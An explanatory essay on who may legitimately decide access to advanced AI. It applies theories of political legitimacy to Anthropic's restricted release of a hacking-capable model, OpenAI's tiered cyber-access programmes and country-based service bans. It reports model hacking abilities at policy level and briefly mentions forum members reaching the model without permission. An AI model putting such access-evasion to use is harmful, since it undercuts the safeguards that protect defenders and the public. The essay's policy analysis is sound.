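# Who has the right to decide who gets advanced AI: private developers, states and international bodies

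## What it means to have the right to decide

A small number of companies develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, known in the industry as frontier models, and largely decide who may use them. For some years, choosing customers was mainly a commercial matter. It became a political one once the models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, because that ability helps defenders repair computer networks and attackers break into them. Technology that serves both peaceful and harmful purposes is called "dual-use". In April 2026, the American company Anthropic offered a dual-use model of this kind only to organisations it chose, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Many governments wanted such a model too, and since June 2026 the United States government has overridden some of the companies' choices.

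Philosophers and social scientists have argued for centuries about what entitles one party to decide for others, mostly with states in mind. Their distinctions also apply to companies and international bodies, though sometimes imperfectly.

### Ability, permission and authority

Three claims about a company that controls a frontier model are easy to confuse: that it is able to decide who gets access, that the law permits it to decide, and that it has the authority to decide.

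A developer's ability to decide who gets its model depends on how it supplies the model. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that result from training, which are stored in files that can be copied like any others. A developer that wants to keep control leaves these files on computers it owns or rents, and customers send requests over the internet and get back the model's answers. Under this arrangement, called hosted access, the developer can check who the customer is, block some requests, alter the model or end the service for as long as the service runs. But anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer, retrain it to remove its safeguards, and pass on copies. The developer cannot get the weights back, so once it publishes them, it can no longer decide who uses the model.

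Permission is a matter of law. In a market economy, sellers may normally choose their customers within the limits of competition and discrimination law, and a legislature can change those limits. In *The Legitimation of Power*, the political theorist David Beetham (1991) treats legality as a first condition of rightful power. He adds that people who dispute a power often dispute the law behind it, so appealing to that law will not satisfy them.

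Authority is the right to make decisions that others have reason to accept as settled. A man who parks his lorry across a road is able to decide who gets past, and if he owns the road, the law may permit him to. This leaves open whether the waiting drivers have any reason to accept his decisions as settled, beyond the fact that he is blocking their way.

### Good results and the right to rule

Companies and governments usually defend their control of a dangerous technology by its results. The philosopher A. John Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, explains why such a defence, even when it succeeds, does not establish a right to decide. To justify an institution, on his account, is to answer the objections to having it by showing that it is morally acceptable and better than the feasible alternatives. A state's legitimacy, by contrast, is its right to be "the exclusive imposer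 of binding duties on its subjects", to have them comply, and to use force if they do not. That right depends on the state's actual dealings with each of its subjects. Simmons takes the idea from John Locke, who held that nobody comes under another's political power without consenting to it.

He compares the state to a business. A business may be a good thing to have and may treat its clients very well, but it still has no right to have you as a client. Likewise, an outside power might use force to impose on a people a modest state that protects everyone and takes nothing beyond what protection requires. That state could be of a perfectly justifiable kind and still have no more right to enforce justice there than some group of its own subjects.

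Suppose a company gives its model only to people who repair software, and computer break-ins fall as a result. That would be a strong justification for the scheme, but it would leave open whether the company had any right to make that decision for a foreign ministry it had turned away.

Many philosophers reject the sharp line that Simmons draws, and he calls the Lockean approach the minority one. The rival view goes back to Immanuel Kant, who argued that people cannot securely enjoy their rights without a common legal order, so everyone has a duty to enter one. On this view, the need for the state also gives it the right to command. The parallel argument about AI would be that somebody has to control a model that can break into hospitals, so whoever controls it has the right to. Simmons replies to Kant that a general duty to live under some legal order does not explain why someone must obey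 one particular state. Likewise, the need for someone to control a dangerous model does not show that the company that trained it has the right to do so.

States also struggle to pass the Lockean test, however, because hardly anyone chose the state they live in. If the absence of actual consent disqualifies a company, it also disqualifies most governments with respect to most of their citizens, and certainly with respect to foreigners. A critic who uses the test against a company but would give the decision to a ministry therefore needs to explain why the ministry has the right to decide. Simmons does allow that legitimacy can be partial, since it depends on each person's consent. A company might thus have authority over customers who freely accepted its terms, but not over anyone else.

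In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) argues that safety audits and benchmark scores measure an AI system's performance, and that treating them as proof that its rule is acceptable confuses performance with authorisation. He cites social media platforms, which gave far more people the means to speak and organise, yet the public still came to ask why a few firms should set the rules of speech. Some firms responded by improving their procedures. Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews decisions about users' posts and publishes its reasoning. In his view, such bodies make decisions less arbitrary and can legitimate how a company uses its power, but they cannot explain why the company should hold that power.

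### Believing in a right and having one

Abiri's evidence is about what people accept, and he explicitly uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, meaning that those subject to a power believe its holder has it rightfully. Normative legitimacy is the right itself, whether or not anyone believes in it. Public anger at the platforms shows that they lack sociological legitimacy, but it is at most a hint about whether they have normative legitimacy.

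The sociological sense of legitimacy comes from *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) by Max Weber, one of the founders of sociology. Weber observed that habit, personal advantage and solidarity are not enough to sustain a system of authority, so every such system also tries "to establish and to cultivate the belief in its 'legitimacy'". This helps explain why people obey. But as Simmons points out, it is a badly mistaken account of what makes power rightful, because it would let a ruler acquire the right to rule by indoctrinating people.

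Beetham also thinks that defining legitimacy as belief is poor social science. If the powerful can produce belief, that definition implies that the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because their public relations were poor. He argues instead that a power relationship is legitimate "because it can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people involved, not because they believe it is legitimate. His example is the British voting system, which increasingly produced parliaments out of proportion to the votes cast. British society believed in representation, so the system's legitimacy was weakening before the public said so.

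Beetham looks for three kinds of evidence: whether the holder acquired and uses the power lawfully, whether the rules behind it fit the society's values, and whether people have done things that count as consent in that society, such as voting, swearing an oath or signing a contract. An organisation that signs up for an AI company's model and accepts its terms has performed an act of consent, but a government that the company has denied access has not, even if most people say in a poll that they trust the company.

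### Where a right to decide might come from

Consent is the Lockean answer, and few deciders of any kind can meet it in full. Two other normative accounts are less demanding.

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz says the basic problem is how subjecting one's will to another's could ever be justified. His answer starts from the reasons people already have. According to his "normal justification thesis", quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Legitimacy*, the usual way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the other is likely to comply better with her own reasons by accepting the first person's directives as binding than by working things out for herself. A directive then replaces some of her reasons rather than being weighed with the rest, because the gain comes from not reopening the question each time.

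Suppose a developer tells a hospital's network manager never to let its model run unattended on live equipment. She wants to keep patients safe, and she knows much less than the developer about how the model fails. She will probably keep patients safer if she treats the instruction as binding, so on Raz's account the developer has authority over her in this matter. The argument does not extend very far. A health ministry that the developer refuses to supply also wants to keep patients safe, and it is not obvious that it can do so better without the model. Deciding who gets a scarce defensive tool first also requires judging whose hospitals matter most, and knowing how the model works does not make anyone an expert on that.

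Critics have long complained that Raz's test is too permissive. *The Limits of Razian Authority* separates two versions of the complaint. Kenneth Einar Himma alleges that Raz's test puts no limits on what an authority may order. The essay rejects this version because Raz does set such limits, if reluctantly. Scott Hershovitz alleges that the test puts no limits on how an authority makes decisions, so a rational and expert dictator would pass. The essay finds this version stronger. In *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, Hershovitz concludes that Raz's thesis is inadequate as a test for political authorities. The objection matters for AI because the people who know most about a model are usually those who built it and profit from it.

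The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane start from institutions. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, ask what could give a right to rule to bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) or the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which no electorate controls. They find three familiar answers wanting:

- The consent of states is not enough, because many states are tyrannies and have no legitimacy to pass on.
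- The consent of democratic states is better but still not enough. For a weak democracy, membership of the WTO is "hardly voluntary", given the cost of staying out, and democratic governments tend to neglect the interests of foreigners.
- Democracy on a world scale is out of reach, since there is no global public that deliberates together.

Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, an institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. It should not persist in violating basic human rights, and it should provide benefits that no feasible alternative would provide to a significantly greater degree. It should also have integrity, meaning that its actions roughly match the procedures and goals it professes. One of their examples of failure is the IMF of the 1990s, which relaxed its own lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. Buchanan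 and Keohane do not treat the last three, substantive criteria as strict requirements. The more of them an institution meets, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to the right to decide.

Outsiders can rarely check such things directly, so Buchanan and Keohane also require openness. The institution must publish usable information, justify its more consequential policies in public, and let outsiders contest even the terms on which it is held accountable. In a comparison they borrow from economics, a buyer may reasonably assume the worst about a used car if the seller will not let a mechanic look at it.

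Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for bodies that states create, and a company has no member states to give or withdraw consent. Bernstein (2011), in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non-state global governance*, examines whether the two kinds of institution face the same requirements by asking, in each setting, which communities have to accept the institution's authority and which wider norms they bring to it. In a later lecture, Keohane adapted the standard to places that lack both strong government and a genuine democratic public. The demand for public reasons is the easiest part of the standard to apply elsewhere. On this point Buchanan and Keohane refer to work by Norman Daniels and James Sabin on health insurers, which also have to tell people that they will not get something they need. Consent is the hardest part to apply, and without it a private company lacks the authorisation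 it ought to have.

### Five questions for any decider

Put together, these accounts yield five questions that apply equally to a company, a government department and a treaty organisation.

1. Who authorised the decider? Simmons looks for an actual transaction between ruler and ruled, Beetham for acts of consent, and Buchanan and Keohane for the agreement of democratic states.
2. By what published criteria does it decide? Nobody can tell whether an institution keeps to its own rules if the rules are secret.
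3. What reasons does it give? Buchanan and Keohane require public justification. On Raz's account, too, a person needs some explanation in order to judge whether she really does better by going along.
4. What appeal is there? Abiri calls for an impartial second look, with the power to correct both the outcome and the rule that produced it.
5. To whom does it answer? Accountability requires a standard, information, and someone able to impose a cost for failure. Buchanan and Keohane note that the World Bank had plenty of it, but towards its biggest donors and not towards the people its rules affected.

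The list omits good results because they bear on whether an arrangement is worth having, which is Simmons's question of justification. A body that answered all five questions well but then committed grave abuses would still fail Buchanan and Keohane's standard.

In a simple example, a drought leaves a valley with one working well, on a farmer's land, and every morning the farmer decides which households may draw water. Nobody authorised her to do this, but she can because she owns the land. She has posted no criteria, although the neighbours notice that families with infants go first. She gives reasons if asked, and the only way to appeal is to ask her again. She is accountable to the bank that holds her mortgage, but only for her repayments.

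She could pin a rota to the gate, explain each refusal in writing and invite a retired judge to hear complaints, all without giving anything up. That would improve the answers on criteria, reasons and appeal, and probably make the valley fairer. But no household would have authorised her, and none could remove her, which is Abiri's point about the Oversight Board. If she instead handed the well to a committee that the households elect, authorisation and accountability would change at once, even if the committee was worse at rationing water.

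### When a seller rules

An obvious objection is that a seller who chooses its customers doesn't rule anyone. A baker who turns someone away hasn't given an order or punished anyone. Simmons's comparison even seems to favour the seller. He objects to institutions that force themselves on the unwilling, whereas a government that is refused a model it wants is left in the same position as before.

The reply is correct for most sales, because the customer can go to another baker. But Buchanan and Keohane use "ruling" to cover more than giving orders. It also includes making rules and attaching burdens or benefits to compliance, which is why they can say that the WTO rules its members although they are legally free to leave. A company can be in a similar position. Suppose a group of hospitals has built its defences around a hosted model and the developer announces a new condition of use. The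 hospitals can refuse, but they then lose the service. If they cannot manage without the model and nobody else sells one as good, the condition works much as a regulation would.

This requires both dependence and a lack of substitutes. A portrait painter has no exact substitute, but few people depend on her work. A shop may depend on its accountant but find another within a month. A ministry can depend on a model it has never used if attackers have something similar and no other tool finds the weaknesses in its systems in time. Such a situation can change quickly. An equally good model from a rival gives customers a choice again, and published weights let them run the model without relying on the original host.

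Sales of advanced AI can also affect people who are not customers, such as patients whose records sit on a hospital's network, or residents of a country whose police buy a tool for breaking into phones. These people are not party to the agreement between buyer and seller, so it cannot settle the matter on their behalf. Some philosophers go further and hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, a view called the all-affected principle, but the problem remains even if one rejects that principle. Ordinary sales, such as gun sales, can also harm strangers, and governments commonly restrict whom those sellers may serve. Where no such rules exist, the decision is left to the seller.

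None of this means the company has to supply everyone who asks. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", the assumption that an institution must do something merely because it can and nobody else is doing it. A government that a company turns away may have a sound complaint about who made the decision and how, even if it has no claim to the model.

Deciders seldom leave the question of authorisation blank. What they put forward is usually one or more of the following grounds:

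- Knowledge: the decider understands the technology and its dangers better than the people it decides for.
- Property: the decider made or owns the thing, and an owner may choose with whom to share it.
- Delegation: someone who already had the authority handed the decision over.
- Conscience: nobody may force the decider to take part in what it believes to be wrong.
- Election: the people subject to the decision chose the decider and can vote it out.
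- Treaty: the states that the decision binds agreed in advance on who would make it.

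## Project Glasswing: a company chooses who may use a model that can hack

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, but said it did not plan to offer the model to the public, because of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run many firewalls. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at programming and reasoning, and expected other developers' models to have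 them before long.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven named partners instead of releasing it publicly. They were Apple, the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got the model. The recipients were to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, and fix them before attackers found them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

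### Which governments got the model

All eleven named partners were from the United States, as a New York Times report in the Miami Herald, *Anthropic's New AI Model Sets Off Global Alarms*, pointed out two weeks later. Britain was the only other country with access. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, confirmed in its own evaluation that Mythos could carry out complex attacks that no earlier model had completed.

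Other governments met with Anthropic but did not get access to Mythos. The European Commission had met the company at least three times by late April but still had no access because, an EU official said, the two sides had not agreed on how to share the model. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, met Anthropic employees in San Francisco and gained what she called "meaningful insight" into how Mythos works. Anthropic also turned down a request from a member of a Chinese think tank. The company told the newspaper that it was limiting access for safety and security reasons, and that the organisations asking for it might differ in their ability to evaluate such a model safely.

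Central banks worried because banks run on the same software as everyone else. The European Central Bank (ECB) began asking banks about their defences. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's Bundesbank, said that all relevant institutions should have the technology "to avoid competitive distortions", as Bloomberg Government reported in *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). In Singapore, the Monetary Authority called in the heads of the major banks, and on 5 May a minister, Tan Kiat How, told parliament that it had no direct access to Mythos as a government and that nobody should assume the government would always get frontier models early. ORF Middle East, a think tank that collected many of these reactions, noted that none of the institutions could compel a private American company to supply them. Not all of them wanted wider distribution. FINMA, the Swiss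 financial regulator, warned that uncontrolled availability of such models would itself be a "systemic risk".

Anthropic wanted to admit more organisations, but at the end of April an unnamed official told the Wall Street Journal that the White House opposed its plan to go from roughly 50 organisations to 120. The Next Web, in *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*, gave two reasons for the objection. The first was the risk of misuse, and the second was that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more users without degrading the service to federal agencies, including the National Security Agency. The second reason concerned which users should have priority, not whether the 70 extra organisations could be trusted.

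### What Anthropic disclosed in June

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, after what it described as several weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry and the United States government. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the new organisations by industry, listing power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and includes many suppliers whose code many others rely on. It also contains the closest thing to public admission criteria that Glasswing had in its first months. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. A successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

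Anthropic presented the figure of 100 million as a description of most partners, not as a threshold, and did not explain how it arrived at the estimates. As a guide to choosing partners, the figure has some merit, because a repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it, including ministries in countries that Anthropic never considered. But the figure also favours makers of software used around the world over the national institutions of small countries. Singapore has about six million inhabitants, so even a very damaging attack on its hospitals or tax office could not affect anywhere near 100 million people.

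Anthropic did not say in the announcement what the security requirements were, whom it had turned down or why. It told reporters that it was "not disclosing the specific organizations or the list of countries publicly", according to IDM, an Australian trade publication. The Financial Times did report a list of countries: Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Switzerland and seven members of the European Union. Business Today (2026) also named the NATO alliance and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the organisations admitted. The reported list does not include Singapore or any country in Africa or Latin America. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, later discussed access for allied governments.

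### OpenAI's verified users

In February, two months before Glasswing, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot programme for people who do defensive security work. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it would extend the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Participants at its highest level could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model that refuses fewer security tasks.

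OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the risk depends on the user as well as the model, so the company should verify identities, apply clear and objective criteria, and automate the process as far as it can. OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Axios, in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them.

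The two companies were offering different things, so this is less of a rebuke to Glasswing than it sounds. GPT-5.4-Cyber was less capable than Mythos at finding flaws, and OpenAI became more selective about who could use its strongest models as they improved. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that in May the company limited the preview of its next security model to defenders of critical infrastructure. By August it had two tiers under the name Daybreak: Blue, for most defenders, and Red, for teams that simulate attacks.

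OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how much help users got at different access tiers. OpenAI gave its models requests for advanced techniques, such as getting round a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. The specialised model that came with Red access completed 95% of them. The general model completed 2% for users with Blue access, the tier OpenAI had opened broadly to verified users, and 1.5% for people with no special access. Blue access therefore made almost no difference for the riskiest kinds of work.

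In September OpenAI limited the most advanced security features of its new Astra model to a small group of testers, and acknowledged that this would stop some legitimate defensive work (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). In November it offered a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a handful of approved customers, with wider access to follow. Shao adds in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (2026) that Google had begun to give vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual restrictions on hacking.

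Anthropic moved in the opposite direction over the same months. In June it released a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block most hacking work. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how Anthropic began in August to put the successor to Mythos Preview inside security products. Customers get a suggested repair or an alert but cannot give the model their own instructions. Many more organisations can therefore benefit without Anthropic having to judge how far to trust each one.

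By autumn the two schemes looked much alike. Both companies gave a wide group of vetted users a restricted service and kept the most dangerous abilities for a short list of users. How dangerous a company considered its best model predicted its conduct better than its stated principles about access did.

### The argument from knowledge and necessity

The first argument for letting Anthropic decide is that it knew more about the model than the federal officials it briefed. It had spent weeks testing the model before April, and the officials depended largely on what it told them.

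The company also had no public rule to apply. ECB president Christine Lagarde praised it for limiting access. She also said that everybody wanted a framework to work within but that she did not think one existed, The Irish Times reported in *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026).

Anthropic could not avoid deciding who got the model, since releasing it to everyone or to no one would also have been a decision. If it had released the model to everyone, criminals would have got it on the same day as hospitals. If it had released it to no one, the flaws would have stayed in place for someone else's model to find, and in June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

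Many outsiders accepted at least part of this. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met the company on 14 April and called its decision to withhold the model responsible, according to Global News' *Canada's AI minister says Anthropic withholding Mythos is 'responsible'* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026) concluded that simply releasing a model with such abilities would be irresponsible.

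People could approve of withholding the model and still be unhappy with the list of who got access. In the Senate of Canada, Senator Carignan asked the minister, Solomon, whether he had talked to Anthropic about including Canada so that the country could test its own systems. Global News (2026) reported that Canada's government joined Glasswing on 2 June.

The argument is a convincing reason not to release the model to everyone, but a much less convincing reason for Anthropic to choose the users. By Joseph Raz's test, Anthropic's knowledge of the model gives it authority over how a bank should keep Mythos contained, but not over how to choose between an American power company and a Singaporean ministry, or between London and Berlin. Plattner's agency surely knows more than any AI developer about which German networks most need protection. Anthropic did give a reason within its expertise when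 it said that applicants might differ in their ability to evaluate the model safely. That could well apply to a small water utility, but it is harder to see how it would apply to a large country's national cybersecurity agency, and Anthropic did not publicly claim that it did.

In its April announcement, Anthropic wrote that these new abilities were another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". This is a view about international politics that many people in those countries will share. Knowing how Mythos breaks into Linux does not qualify anyone to hold that view on behalf of Brazil or Indonesia.

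The appeal to necessity has a different weakness. It holds only until the proper authority can take over. A passer-by at a road accident may direct traffic, and drivers should follow her signals, because nobody else is there to do it. When the police arrive, she should hand over to them, even if she has kept the traffic moving smoothly.

Anthropic seems to have recognised this. Its April announcement suggested that an independent body of private and public organisations might be the ideal home for such work in the medium term. Six months later the company was still deciding who got access, though it reviewed the most sensitive applications with the United States government. It could fairly reply that no other body had come forward to take over, at least none that governments outside the United States had agreed to trust. But the longer a company uses an emergency to justify its control, the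 greater its duty to explain what it has done to end that emergency.

Anthropic also created the danger by training the model, and creating a danger does not give a company the right to choose who is protected from it. The usual answer is that other developers would have built such a model anyway, and the evidence suggests they would have. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in the same month, and it became the second model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that the British institute uses as a test. But even if the danger was coming whatever Anthropic did, that does not explain why the first developer to build such a model should choose whom to protect.

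### Whether better criteria would help

Eduardo Levy Yeyati, a former chief economist of Argentina's central bank, told the New York Times that people should worry when a company can restrict frontier AI by criteria that are "opaque and unappealable". Anthropic could remove the opacity by publishing its criteria. But any criteria specific enough to settle real choices among countries would still be political.

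Suppose Anthropic adopted the rule that its models should strengthen democracies, which fits what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said about defending them. The company would have to decide which states are democratic enough. Political scientists disagree about how to measure democracy, and measuring it as events unfold is especially hard. Anthropic would need policies for an ally whose government had begun to jail journalists, and for a country where two rival governments both asked for help protecting the ministries. It would be taking sides if it supplied one of them, but refusing both could let the one with the better hackers win. Small democracies that did get the model might face demands from powerful neighbours to share it.

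A more modest rule would be to give credible defenders access first. Who counts as a credible defender is close to a technical question within the security industry, but not between countries. A company in San Francisco would naturally think of the firms that run the systems Americans use, while a citizen of Chile or Ghana may think of her own government's cybersecurity agency.

This objection still allows private bodies to make some choices with political effects. A medical charity makes such a choice when it sends surgeons to one war and not another, and few people think it should have to ask permission. Anthropic's case differs mainly in whether those passed over can turn to someone else. In mid-April a finance ministry that wanted a model as good as Mythos had no other supplier. By November OpenAI and Google were vetting customers for their own models, so a refusal from Anthropic mattered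 less. But the choice was still narrow, because all three companies are subject to the US government.

Anthropic's commercial interests make its selection even harder to judge. In April it was considering investment offers that valued it at more than $900 billion, and publicly calling a product too powerful to sell is good advertising. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called the launch "very much a PR play", although he added that the people who were panicking about its implications were right. Three of the eleven named partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. They maintain so much of the world's software that any sensible list would have included them, so an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic chose them for security or for business.

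OpenAI's choices are open to the same doubt. Shao reports that the company sees security as an important way to win more business customers, in a market that the research firm Gartner expects to reach $51.3 billion in 2026.

### What the partners found, and what they fixed

In an update of 22 May, also headed *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

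Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were as severe as the model had estimated.

Repairs went far more slowly. By the update, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75. Some of the gap is due to timing, because the industry customarily allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. By September, according to the security researcher Patrick Garrity, only 10% of the flaws the model had found had reached the disclosure stage, and fewer than 1% had a fix.

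The shortage of repairs supports Anthropic's preference for organisations that maintain software, since a ministry that finds a flaw in someone else's program usually has to wait for its maker to fix it. The shortage also gives those without access a better reason to complain, because until a flaw is fixed, the partner that found it can take precautions, while outside organisations running the same program do not know they need to.

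According to The Next Web, some members of a private internet forum got into Mythos without permission on the same day that Anthropic announced it. For a time, they could apparently use a model that the BSI could not. Two weeks later, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of such access. This weakens the argument from knowledge where it is most persuasive, on the safe handling of the model.

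Some researchers also doubt how large an advance Mythos was. An independent security researcher pointed out that, by Anthropic's own account, Mythos's tests based on the Firefox browser had it exploit flaws that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already found. Almost every successful attack in those tests relied on the same two flaws. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw that Anthropic had presented as a frontier discovery.

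These doubts weaken both the case for withholding Mythos and the complaints about being refused it. If other models could find most of the same flaws, withholding Mythos protected the public less than Anthropic suggested, and Singapore lost less by going without it. The Firefox tests give Anthropic's decision some support, because if Mythos's main advance was in exploiting flaws, it was most useful to attackers. Defenders do use exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, but they mainly need to find and fix flaws.

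### The five questions applied

Anthropic chose who could use the model in April without authorisation from anyone outside the company. The organisations that signed up consented to its terms, and so did Canada's government when it joined in June, but Singapore's government did not. The White House's involvement brought in an elected government, but only Americans elect it.

Anthropic improved its criteria most. On 6 October it opened three tiers of access to applicants, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out what each requires. An individual researcher can apply for the lowest tier with an identity check and a description of the work. A firm that tests other companies' defences can support an application for the middle tier with a professional accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A government team has to name its leader and confirm that someone with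 authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Existing Glasswing members moved to the top tier, which covers work on systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Most of these requirements concern identity, competence and security, on which a developer's judgement is worth most. Meeting them does not guarantee approval.

OpenAI also publishes the factors it considers when assessing applicants for Daybreak: identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen the wider "cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor gives OpenAI a good deal of discretion.

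Anthropic explained at length why it was withholding the model, but never publicly explained why it admitted some organisations and not others. Under the October rules, applicants receive a decision or a request for more information by email, with no promise of an explanation.

Unsuccessful applicants cannot appeal to an independent body. They may apply to Anthropic again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. These arrangements fall well short of the impartial second look that Gilad Abiri calls for.

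Anthropic promised in April to report publicly within 90 days and did so in about half that time. This gave outsiders some information, but they had no way to penalize the company for a bad choice. Investors and large customers have some leverage over it, and the United States government has a great deal. Anthropic says it reviews every application for the top tier with that government, so a foreign electricity company that wants the fullest access now has to satisfy both.

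## Refusing customers by country and by owner

Glasswing concerned one dangerous model and a few hundred organisations. AI companies turn away far more people through their terms of service, which limit even ordinary products to listed countries. People elsewhere cannot become customers, whatever they want the model for.

### The lists and how they grew

OpenAI lists the countries and territories where customers may use its API, the interface that connects other companies' software to its models. It doesn't list the places it excludes, so readers have to infer them. It may block anyone who uses the API, or offers it to others, outside the listed places. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* adds that the company also blocks customers who pay by a method from outside the listed countries.

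In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers by email that it would enforce its list of supported countries more strictly from 9 July. The news report *OpenAI to restrict API access for unsupported countries in July* describes a developer who got the warning and wanted to comply, but could not tell which of several projects the forbidden traffic came from. The developer had to ask OpenAI's support team repeatedly before learning that the traffic came from China or Hong Kong. OpenAI gave no public reason for the block except that it did not support those places.

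Anthropic's terms already excluded China, but Chinese companies were reaching its models through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore barred any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer, and that the companies might also use its models to improve their own through distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers. It wrote that responsible AI companies should make sure that the technology serves "US and allied strategic interests".

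An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule could reduce revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" and that rivals might win the lost business, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. Anthropic's willingness to risk that revenue is some evidence that it meant what it said about security, although keeping its models away from Chinese competitors also has commercial value.

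The current wording took effect on 12 November 2026, along with the changes in Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026). Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) found the old and new country lists identical, although many Russian outlets had reported a new ban. The rules exclude people who are physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there, those companies' employees abroad, and any company, wherever it is based, in which people or organisations from such a region hold a controlling stake. In an example from Charter 97's *Сотрудникам белорусских компаний запретили работать с Claude даже за границей* (2026), a software developer who lives in Poland but works for a company registered in Belarus may not use Claude for that job, even through a cloud provider or an authorised reseller.

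Anthropic has not explained how it will check who people work for. Since April it has asked some users for a government ID and a selfie. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) collected reports from users who showed Chinese passports. Some lost their accounts after Anthropic accepted the passports, while others kept access. A passport proves nationality, which the rules do not mention, so a Chinese citizen who lives in Paris and works for a French firm is eligible. The reports do not prove that Anthropic applies a hidden nationality test, since access from inside China can also trigger a check. But users who lose their accounts cannot easily tell which rule they broke.

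OpenAI has focused on intermediaries, which can hide where a user is. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), services that connect users directly to OpenAI's models must have its approval starting 20 November 2026 and must investigate suspected violations.

At a conference in Singapore in April 2026, a member of a Chinese think tank asked for Beijing to have access to Mythos, and Anthropic declined. American officials told the New York Times that the Chinese government had almost certainly directed the request. China's embassy in Washington said that it did not know of the request and denied that the government had any connection with it. Anthropic gave no separate public reason for the refusal, but its terms already denied China access to even its least capable model.

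### What the law required

The United States bans most trade with Cuba, Iran and North Korea, so American companies had little choice but to refuse customers there. The law on Russia is narrower. Since September 2024 it has prohibited certain cloud services, such as those for managing a business or designing products, but not all online services.

In China, American sanctions and export rules apply to named companies and to military and intelligence users, not to the whole country. Before June 2026, American export controls mainly targeted chips and hardware and did little to limit foreign access to models, according to the German broadcaster DW. An ordinary Chinese manufacturer could therefore lawfully have used a hosted American model in 2024 or 2025. When OpenAI tightened its block, for example, Microsoft said it would keep offering OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese customers through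 its own cloud service.

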